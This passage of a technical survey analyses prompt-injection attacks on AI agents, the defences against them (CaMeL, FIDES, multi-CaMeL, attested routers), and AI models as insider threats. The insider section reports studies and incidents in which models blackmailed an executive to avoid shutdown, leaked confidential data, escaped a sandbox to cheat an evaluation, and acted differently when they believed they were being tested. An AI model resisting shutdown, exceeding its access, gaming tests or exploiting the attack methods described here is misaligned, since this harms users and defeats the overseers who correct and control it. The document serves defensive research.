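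The researchers tested two small models with six adaptive attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. RETA reduced the average attack success rate from 32.1% to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The most successful attack against RETA on Qwen3-4B was a search attack modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, which succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases. This attacker received the user's request at the start and the full transcript after each attempt.

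RETA's rule works poorly for requests that leave details for the agent to find, such as the one to pay the electricity bill. The researchers found that agents sometimes rejected information they needed and left the user's task unfinished. In other cases, the agent correctly said that an injected instruction was untrustworthy but still carried it out.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, examines the choice of training attacks more closely. The team compared two attacking models, PISmith and RL-Hammer. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33%. But when the team used reinforcement learning to train defenders on these attacks, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks did worse. The most effective of three new attacks broke it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the defender trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

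Training against PISmith's attacks also produced the weaker defender in three of the four combinations of model and training method. PISmith's extra successes probably came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. PIPETTE therefore rewards new strategies, as RETA does. It also gives the defender feedback on individual tokens, so the defender can learn where it went wrong and not just that the run failed. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0–10% of the time across three models, and the agents completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

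### The strength of the attackers

The low success rates for RETA and PIPETTE are encouraging, but the attackers were probably much weaker than those in the study of 12 defences. Similar search attacks on Meta-SecAlign's method had very different results in three of the papers.

| Study | Model | Attempts per case | No defence | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 800 | 100% | 96% |
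| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% |
| RETA | Qwen3-4B | 200 | 57.5% | 25% |
| RETA | Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 35% | 20% |

The search attack broke only 35% of RETA's cases on undefended Llama-3.1-8B, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which a simple static attack already worked on the undefended model. Because the attack fails so often without a defence, its failure against a defended model can't show that the defence is strong.

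The number of attempts explains part of the difference, but the attacking model also matters. Nasr et al. and Chen et al. used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the preliminary experiments for PIPETTE used a model with about four billion parameters. Attacks on smaller victim models may also fail because those models are bad at using tools.

RETA's search attacker was also given little information about the defence. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything about RETA except its secret credentials, but the attacking model was told only that the target was a defended agent whose behaviour it could observe. A better-informed attacker might have done better, as one did against MELON.

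Stronger tests are becoming affordable. Chen and colleagues released a version of the search attack that costs less than $200 to run on all 80 AgentDojo cases, even if it uses every attempt. They also found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help write such attacks, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and some other models will help.

### What this means for an attacker who reads the session

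He and colleagues use separate names for adaptive attackers who know the defence and those who keep revising their injections. The tests also differ in how much of the session the attacker sees.

| Test | What the attacker sees of the session | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini study | A fixed request, but not the conversation or private data | One injection works in unfamiliar conversations |
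| Search attack on 12 defences | The agent's output after each attempt | One of 800 attempts works |
| Contest | The user's task and the agent's reasoning and tool calls | A submission works, with repeated attempts allowed |
| SecPO | The user's prompt and the legitimate data | One of 800 attempts works |
| RETA | The user's request and the full transcript after each attempt | One of 200 attempts works |
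| PIPETTE | The full record of the run after each attempt | One of about 250 attempts works |

A defence that fails against the search attack will probably also fail against an attacker who has read the session and can test injections on a good copy of the agent. That attacker can start with details the search attack had to discover, test in private and send only the best injection, though it might still fail on the live agent.

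An attacker who can read the agent's context but has no copy of the agent may get only one attempt. The success rates in these studies don't apply to that attacker. The attempt counts don't apply either, because the search attack often started without details that this attacker would have.

When a defence survives an attack, the result applies only to attackers who know no more than the one tested. SecPO's attacker already knew the user's prompt and the surrounding data, so an outsider who stole those would have no more information than the tested attacker. But if Spotlighting uses random markers, its 47% on GPT-5 Mini could understate how often an attacker succeeds after copying the markers from the live session.

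These tests also limited the attacker to putting text into the data the agent read, whereas a malicious router can alter the agent's tool calls. RETA's tests covered one session at a time, so they don't show what happens if an attacker plants something in the agent's memory and returns later.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. In most of the chosen scenarios, no injection could have worked against these defences, even if the attacker could read the session, because the injected text had no influence over which tools the agent called.

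## Defences that limit what injected text can do and what components can see

An attacker who can make 800 attempts needs only one to succeed. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, avoids this problem by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. Other defences limit how much of the session a tool, router or another agent can see.

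### How CaMeL carries out a task

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between a model that plans and a model that reads. Ordinary code connects the two. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which for the electricity bill would go like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in restricted Python that finds the latest bill, extracts the amount and account number, and makes one payment.
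2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the mail tool. It stores the email as a variable, which the planning model never sees.
3. The program gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools, and asks for an amount and an account number.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written in advance checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. The rule allows or blocks the call.

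If the email contains a request for a second transfer, only the reading model receives it. The request might make that model return the wrong amount, but it can't add another payment to the program, which contains only one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the program asks for approval when a bill is over €100, an attacker can avoid that branch by lowering the amount, but can't add a new branch.

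The guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker has read. If the attacker's goal requires a tool call that the plan doesn't contain, the chance of success *p(x, s)* in the game described earlier is zero for every text *x*. The best blind attacker and the best context-reading attacker therefore both fail at such goals. The defence has no secret marker to copy, even for an attacker who has the program, the tags and the rules.

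This holds only if the planner's own input is trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly. A user might be tricked into pasting an attacker's text into the request, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two side channels, one of which leaks information through errors that an attacker can trigger. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss another flaw, in which the interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

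CaMeL controls actions but not whether what the agent writes is true, so it is not designed to stop injected text from producing a misleading summary.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

### A changed account number

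Like any fixed plan, CaMeL's program can still pay the €80 to an attacker who has replaced the account number in the bill. The reading model correctly extracts the false number, and the program sends the payment there without violating control-flow integrity.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the planner from the reader doesn't by itself protect the values that pass between them. CaMeL uses its tags and rules to protect those values. For example, a rule can block an email that would send a confidential document to someone who isn't allowed to read it, even if the reading model supplied the address.

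Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a payment rule that forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. Their system, CaMeLoT, can check such a rule before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite-state model, a map of every path the program could take, and searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can then rewrite the program.

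That rule would stop the theft, but also stop the user from paying the genuine bill, because the company's real account number comes from an email too. A more useful rule needs other information, such as a list of payees the user has saved or the company's digital signature.

Reading the session can help an attacker who works within the plan. For example, an agent might be allowed to pay new accounts up to €100 without approval. An attacker who has read previous bills can keep the amount at €80, while one who can't see the session might choose an amount that triggers an approval request. In the task-tampering tests described earlier, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but also prevented most ordinary tasks, as rules that trust very few sources are likely to do.

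### Information-flow labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES lets the planner choose one step at a time instead of requiring the whole plan in advance. Ordinary code keeps two labels on each piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it.

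Labels combine cautiously. Anything derived from an untrusted text is also untrusted. If *x* and *y* are two pieces of data, only people who may read both can read something derived from both:

$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Ana, Ben and Carl may read an email, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read a report, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, code can check that any action with serious consequences, such as a payment, comes from a trusted context, and that private information goes only to people allowed to read it. In an ordinary agent, the first check would block every payment after the agent had read one untrusted email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text.

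Sometimes the planner has to know what a variable contains. If the user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar whenever an email requests one, the planner can get a yes-or-no answer from an isolated model. An attacker may be able to change that answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. A rule can let the calendar tool act on the answer but not on unrestricted text from the same email.

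Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never against either agent with the rules switched on. The rules reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
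|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, 8 percentage points more than an ordinary agent under the same rules. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, the lead grew to 16 points. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the rules don't allow an untrusted file to control payments.

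The perfect security result came partly from how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo injection targeted it, so the labels covered every place the attacks would come from. A company using FIDES would have to decide what to trust without that information. The attacks were also static. In addition, the rules did not require every argument to be trusted, so an altered account number could still get through.

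FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that private data doesn't flow directly to places an attacker can observe. An attacker may still learn something from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the model's queries and replies. A malicious router can read both, so it gets the private data without needing an injection.

The rule about untrusted actions is harder to defeat because the labels it relies on are stored outside the model. An attacker who reads the session can learn that an email is labelled untrusted, but can't use that knowledge to change the label.

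### Adaptive tests of action limits

These defences have undergone much less adaptive testing than detectors and warnings. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, tested Progent. Code enforces Progent's tool restrictions, but a model writes and updates them. The researchers therefore disguised the malicious action as a routine step that was already approved, hoping the model would loosen the restrictions.

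The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, possibly because the disguise made the injection less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced utility under the standard attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

*AutoDojo* used an automated attacker that learned only whether its injections worked. It tested five defences that had nearly stopped static attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and its attacks succeeded more often than the static ones against every defence except Progent. These results suggest that restrictions enforced by code are harder to beat than detectors, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who uses a permitted tool with a false value.

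### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

The database agent and the coordinator treated the database text as untrusted, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted user request. The notification agent's planner read the attacker's instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

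They also prove that any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data can fail in this way, assuming the agents are flexible enough to pass on one another's results. Securing each agent separately is therefore not enough.

Their 2026 design, multi-CaMeL, splits every message into instructions and data, and the receiving planner gets only the instructions. The data travels separately as variables, with its tags, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the job-applicant example, the notification agent's planner would receive a request to send the supplied text to the named colleague, but not the text itself.

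The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is only about nine successes in 4,745 runs, so the job-applicant attack and the proof are better evidence of the problem than the benchmark.

These tests used no rules about data, so the zero result doesn't cover altered account numbers. The guarantee applies only to agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes instructions from one parent, and not to agents that share memory or message one another freely.

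### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

An agent often learns what to do from what it reads during a task. For example, a shopping site may tell it to log in before paying, and a defence that ignores every outside instruction would leave the purchase unfinished. *AgentDyn* argues that existing benchmarks miss this problem, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works.

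All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require such changes and contain at least one helpful instruction from outside. They take seven steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

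Better models may be able to write plans that anticipate more possibilities. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 13 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and by 27 points for three weaker models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for the two strongest models by less than one further point. But the planner needed a description of each tool's output format, because it had to write code to handle results it hadn't seen.

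A 13-point loss is still large, and no planner can predict every instruction on a website. *DRIFT* (2025) instead lets the plan change under supervision, updating its rules as the agent works. On six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, it completed only slightly fewer than an undefended agent, while CaMeL completed none. But DRIFT also lost a great deal of utility on AgentDyn's longer tasks.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a second model check each proposed tool call. This model receives the user's request and a short record of earlier steps, but not the raw outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user wanted. If the call fails the check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise it.

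AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65% and lowered utility by an average of 1.45%. However, the attacks were handwritten and the checks rely on a model's judgement, so AgentVisor doesn't provide a guarantee like CaMeL's. The short record could also pass on a false account number from the bill.

Information-flow systems can be made less restrictive without giving a model the final decision. Wang and colleagues describe one method, permissive information-flow analysis, which lets agents process untrusted data but blocks its use in particular dangerous actions. According to Costa and colleagues, the method identifies which texts influenced a model's reply and regenerates the reply from only those texts, so restrictions on irrelevant material don't have to apply to the new reply.

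Finally, the agent can ask the user to approve an action that the rules would otherwise block. This would allow the electricity payment, provided the user checks the account number. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent requests make people careless and that attackers can try to deceive the user instead of the model. Approval is probably most useful for rare decisions with a clear question, such as whether to pay a new account.

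### Showing each component less

Another way to protect an agent is to restrict what its components can read. *AgentDyn* describes IsolateGPT, which runs each application in its own environment to limit the flow of data between applications. In the bill-paying example, the mail tool's code could not directly access the payment tool's data.

Isolation doesn't control what the agent itself sends, so it would not have stopped the WhatsApp theft described earlier. The agent also has to limit what it puts into each tool call.

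CaMeL's program limits some of what each tool sees, because it specifies which values go to which tool. A payment tool can receive the amount and account number without the rest of the email they came from. Restricting the format of each field also helps, because a field that accepts only an account number has little room for a copied conversation, unlike a free-text field for "relevant background". Someone other than the tool's author should decide which fields are necessary, since a malicious author can claim to need everything.

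Minimal disclosure can't hide information that a tool needs to do its job, so the search terms sent to a mail tool would still reveal much of the task.

Separate memories limit what an agent can see from other agents and from earlier jobs. As described earlier, agents with private memories exposed much less information to the wrong people than agents with a shared store. Peters-Gill and colleagues recommend care when an agent takes jobs from several others, because text from one job could enter the context of the next. Starting each job with an empty history avoids this but means repeating work. *AgentSys* (2026) proposes a hierarchy of memories for agents.

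### Routers in sealed hardware

An ordinary router has to see a request in plain text to forward it. An attested router does this inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The customer needs proof that the enclave is running an honest program, which attestation provides in four steps:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, checks it, builds the program and computes its hash, a short code that changes if the program changes.
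2. When the customer's software connects, it sends the enclave a new random number.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the running program, the random number and a fingerprint of the connection's security certificate. The number shows that the statement is new, and the fingerprint ties it to this connection.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. It sends the request only if everything matches.

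*The Proxy Knows Too Much* introduced an attested router called AEGIS in June 2026. Its enclave forwards requests only to a fixed list of model providers, and it doesn't change the requests or the replies. Login, billing and account selection stay on the operator's ordinary machine. This keeps the code that handles plain text to 851 lines, which a customer can realistically inspect.

The researchers tested four attacks: rewriting a tool call, replacing a software package with a malicious lookalike, making changes only when a trigger appeared, and copying secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router and none against AEGIS. The researchers also recorded the traffic on the operator's machine and found only encrypted text.

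The researchers planted ten flaws in the code to test how easily customers could inspect it. The coding agent Codex found eight, and Claude Code found all ten. Inspection could therefore catch many dishonest changes, but attestation proves only which program is running, so it can't detect flaws that inspectors miss.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, and 2.0 of those came from the protection itself. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. Agents re-send the session at each step, so a long session would incur the longer delay repeatedly, though each model call already takes about a second.

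The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can reveal the lengths of successive words or word fragments in a streamed reply. An observer may be able to reconstruct some of the text from those lengths. AEGIS doesn't pad messages to disguise their size. It also assumes that the hardware is secure and the model provider is honest, so it would not stop an intruder at a hosting company from copying requests.

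### Against a tool, a router and a neighbouring agent

CaMeL and FIDES keep a tool's results away from the planner, but the planner still reads the tool's description. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that descriptions are trustworthy, but under MCP, a malicious server writes its own descriptions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a description that persuades the planner to include a malicious tool in the plan. A correct rule about who may read private data could still stop the tool from receiving it. But the tool must not be able to choose its own labels, or it could mark false data as trusted.

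A malicious router is more dangerous because CaMeL's plan passes through it on the way back from the model provider. The router could replace the plan with one that contains the attacker's account number. Nikolaou and colleagues' system treats values written directly into a plan as trusted, so its check on the recipient would pass too. An attested router prevents this by protecting the reply as well as the request.

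Multi-CaMeL treats a subordinate agent's reply as data, so a compromised subordinate can return a false value but can't add steps to its parent's plan. But a subordinate treats its parent as the user and has to trust its instructions. If an attacker controls the parent, the subordinate will carry out the attacker's plan unless a separate rule blocks it.

| Attacker's position | Limits on what text can do | Limits on what components can read |
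|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool | Its results can't add steps, but can supply false values. Its description may influence the plan. | It sees only the data sent to it, which may still reveal the task. |
| Malicious router | It can replace the plan before the agent receives it. | Attested hardware stops it from reading or changing messages, but size and timing still leak. |
| Compromised neighbouring agent | Multi-CaMeL contains a subordinate's replies, but not a parent's instructions. | Separate memory hides other work, but the agent still sees the data it is given. |

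## Treating tools, neighbouring agents and the model itself as insiders

Every component of an agent needs some access to do its job, however tightly the agent restricts it. A payment tool has to receive an account number, and the model has to read the whole context. Companies have the same problem with their staff, and security specialists use "insider" to mean someone who could do harm with their legitimate access.

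### Who counts as an insider

Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who "has or had authorized access" to an organisation's assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. People with such access usually also know the organisation's rules, though the definition doesn't require it. A payments clerk, for instance, knows which invoices need a second signature.

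Some older definitions were narrower, such as the one in the Department of Homeland Security's *Combating the Insider Threat* (2014), which counted only people who had intentionally misused their access. The broader definition suits AI agents better because a component can do harm without anyone having designed it to. An intruder may take over an honest toolmaker's server, or a model may follow an injected instruction, much as a clerk might pay a forged invoice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) lists social engineering and accidental disclosure alongside fraud and sabotage.

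The same document counts contractors and trusted business partners as insiders, so a company that supplies a tool or runs a router would qualify, but a stranger who emails a fake electricity bill would not. The words "or had" matter because a tool the user has removed may still hold a working password or may have left text in the agent's memory.

These definitions were written for people. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an insider as a person who betrays trust, but argues that organisations now face artificial insiders too and can manage them with some of the same methods. Under a definition based on access, software counts as an insider if it can reach something valuable and might cause harm, even if it betrays no one.

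### Three insiders in one session

A tool, a neighbouring agent and the agent's own model all fit the definition, but they have different opportunities.

| Insider | How it can write into the session | When it can act | How it could reveal or learn the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised tool | Descriptions and results | When the agent calls it, or when a trigger named in its description appears | From which calls reach it |
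| Neighbouring agent | Messages and shared memory | In any exchange, over many rounds | From refusals and from answers to its questions |
| The agent's own model | Tool calls, messages and its own plan | At every step | From the prompt, from hints after a blocked action and from its training |

An attacker who chooses when to inject succeeds more often and leaves less evidence. In the earlier calculation for task-tampering attacks, an injection succeeded in 17% of suitable sessions and about 4% of all sessions. At those rates, waiting for a suitable session would reduce the number of failures per success from more than 20 to about five, giving the user fewer chances to notice the attack.

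The operator of a compromised tool learns little about the agent's checks. A mail tool that returns a false account number doesn't receive the payment order, so if no money arrives, the operator can't tell whether the model ignored the false number, a rule blocked the payment or the user cancelled it. The automated attackers in the adaptive tests usually got much more feedback after each attempt.

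When an agent refuses a request, a compromised neighbouring agent can ask why and rephrase it. ARGUS and AgentVisor make this easier by giving a blocked agent hints and explanations. These help an honest agent correct a mistake, but if that agent passes them on, a compromised neighbour learns which check to avoid. A designer could send the explanation to a human reviewer and give the agent only a refusal, though honest agents would probably then finish fewer tasks.

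Designers also need to test whether agents are as isolated as intended. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared messages.

The agent's own model is the extreme case of a context reader, because it always reads the full context, including any random marker. It doesn't need to inject anything, because the tool calls are its own output. It can act at any step in a session, but it carries nothing over to the next one unless the agent has a memory. It can learn about a defence from the developer's warnings in the prompt, and may also have learned about it from papers in its training data. Any check is weaker if the model knows about it.

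A model can become an insider if an attacker takes control of it through an injection, or if training leaves it with goals its developers didn't intend. Chu calls the second case an "agentic insider threat" and notes that classifications built around types of attack tend to miss it, because there is no outside attacker.

CaMeL's main guarantee doesn't cover this second case. It concerns outside text, but a planning model that is itself the insider can put a payment to the wrong account into the program from the start. FIDES's rule that serious actions must come from a trusted context has the same gap, since the model could act before the agent has read anything untrusted. The rules that still help are those that apply no matter who proposed the action, such as a list of accounts the payment tool may pay or a limit on who may receive a document.

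### Anthropic's simulated insiders

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in June, tested whether models would behave like malicious insiders with no attacker involved. The study placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where each model had a harmless business goal and could read and send company email.

In the best-known scenario, the model read in the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. The company's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential information to a competitor.

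The blackmail depended on emails in the model's context, which gave it both a reason to act and something to threaten the executive with. The model had permission to read all of them, so access controls that only check whether it may open the mailbox would have detected nothing wrong.

Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced the misconduct but fell far short of eliminating it. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the difference may have other causes, but it is a reason not to rely on good behaviour in tests.

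Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and Lynch and colleagues largely agreed. They had left the models few options besides failure and harm, and had put the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail look like the expected next move. They also reported no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. The 96% figure therefore does not indicate how often an ordinary office agent would blackmail someone, and the models tested are now old. The experiment does show that several models could form a harmful plan from material in their context without an injection, and that a written ban did not reliably stop them.

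Real incidents in 2026 were less dramatic. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions a series that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that in July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. This looks more like an employee breaking the rules to meet a target than one resisting dismissal, a more ordinary and probably more common problem.

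### Nadella's argument and Microsoft's code

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took up the insider framing in an October 2026 essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. Nadella argues that engineers can trace what a traditional program does to a particular piece of code, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. In his view, a company remains responsible for the results whatever assurances the provider gives, so it needs its own controls.

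Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The model proposes actions, and something outside the model determines which ones it may take. He traces this to the 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He would treat both open and closed models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

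He also warns against relying on models to monitor one another. He thinks companies should use models to test each other, but they can end up with an opaque model inside an opaque program, monitored by another opaque model. He wants companies to be able to read a model's reasoning, but doesn't consider that sufficient because nobody yet knows how to make a model's output reliably faithful.

Of Nadella's seven principles, containment is the most relevant to attackers who can read the session. Under this principle, companies should assume from the start that the model is compromised. A compromised model has read everything in the context, so a defence that depends on a session secret would offer no protection. Nadella doesn't draw this conclusion, and his essay is an argument without test results. Microsoft sells identity and security software, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

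The same principle includes what he calls an emergency brake, which lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task. This would be valuable in a task that takes hours, but would do little for the electricity bill, because the agent can send the money seconds after reading the account number, before anyone has a reason to stop it. Payments need a check beforehand, or a delay during which the user can cancel.

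In November, Nadella repeated the argument at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella called for every agent and model to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as employees do. Neely compares this to a bank's register of delegations, which records who may sign for what, so that an analyst doesn't get authority over the treasury account just for being talented.

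Microsoft had taken a different approach a month before the essay, when its AI division published a draft code of conduct for its own models on September 14. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal (September 2026), in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, reports that models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

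A code like this shapes what the model tries to do, while Nadella's controls are meant to work even if the model tries to do something else. A company can use both, but only the controls help once an attacker has taken over the model. Lynch and colleagues' results with written bans are another reason not to rely on the code alone.

### Insider measures that carry over

Some of the relevant advice is more than twenty years old. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommends measures that include least privilege, separation of duties, logging and extra caution with system administrators.

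Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires. For tools, this is the minimal disclosure described earlier. It is harder to apply to the model, which has to read a bill to pay it, but a company can still restrict what the model may do. If the payment tool sends no more than €100 a month to new accounts, attackers can't take more than that through new accounts, whatever they know. They can still take €100 every month if they learn the limit, so it has to be an amount the user can bear to lose.

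Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive action alone. For example, one employee enters a payment and another approves it. If two reviewers each miss 10% of false payments and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the reviewers are two copies of the same model reading the same email, the text that fools one will probably fool the other, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 10%. Nadella's principle that no model should verify its own work is therefore only a minimum. The second reviewer also needs different information, such as the account number on last month's bill.

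Logs are useful only if the insider can't rewrite them. A standard method links the entries with hashes:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, e_t)$$

Here *e* is the new entry, *h* with the subscript *t* − 1 is the previous code and *H* is the hash function. Anyone who alters an old entry changes every code after it. They could recompute those codes, so the program also has to copy the latest one regularly to a machine the agent can't reach. Ordinary software should write the entries, because a model's account of its own actions is unverified.

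Unlike most personnel logs, a complete record of an agent's run contains the agent's context, so the log is another copy of the session that someone could steal, as customers of Together AI and NEAR AI learned. A company can reduce this risk by logging each action with a hash of the text behind it and storing the text separately for a short time. If a model reviews the logs, it also reads whatever the attacker wrote, so the attacker can aim an injection at the reviewing model.

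The log also has to record what the agent had read before it acted. When an employee makes a payment, a name and a time are usually enough to start an investigation. But an agent's payment will carry the agent's identity even if a sentence in an email caused it. ARGUS keeps this kind of information in its graph.

### Deterrence and vetting

Employers deter insiders with the threat of dismissal or prosecution. Software has no career to lose, but the people who supply a tool or router may. A contract or the threat of a lawsuit can therefore influence an established supplier, though it will hardly worry an anonymous seller of cheap router access. For a model, the closest equivalent to dismissal is replacement, and in Anthropic's simulations the prospect of replacement helped prompt the blackmail. The simulations were not a fair test of deterrence, because the model faced replacement whatever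 it did, but they give no reason to expect threats to work.

Employers also judge people by their past conduct, which is informative because someone who behaved well last year is the same person today. But a tool can change suddenly, as the malicious server in Invariant Labs' demonstration did. A model's record applies to only one version, and even that version can behave differently when its context changes. The check therefore has to cover the exact version in use and be repeated after every update.

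Software does have an advantage here, because a company can test it thousands of times before giving it any access. If a model misbehaves in a share *f* of sessions, and the tests resemble real sessions, the chance that *n* tests will reveal it is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a model misbehaves in one session in a thousand, 200 tests have an 18% chance of catching it and 3,000 tests have a 95% chance. But if it misbehaves only when it can tell that the session is real, it will never misbehave in a test, so running more tests won't help.

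Chu concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, but this follows from Chu's definition of the threat as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation. Real models may conceal their behaviour less perfectly. Claude Opus 4, for example, still attempted blackmail in some of the runs it had called a test. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* recommends that the US government evaluate models before and during deployment, and monitor them as well. Evaluation during deployment is more useful against a model that recognises tests, because evaluators can use real sessions.

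The analogy also understates the number of insiders. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI combines the difficult parts of both problems. AI systems need broad and detailed access, as insiders do, and they can outnumber the defenders, as outside attackers can. A company can have a colleague check the work of one clerk it suspects, but it can't do that for ten thousand simultaneous sessions. If those sessions all run on the same model, a flaw in one is likely to be present in the rest.
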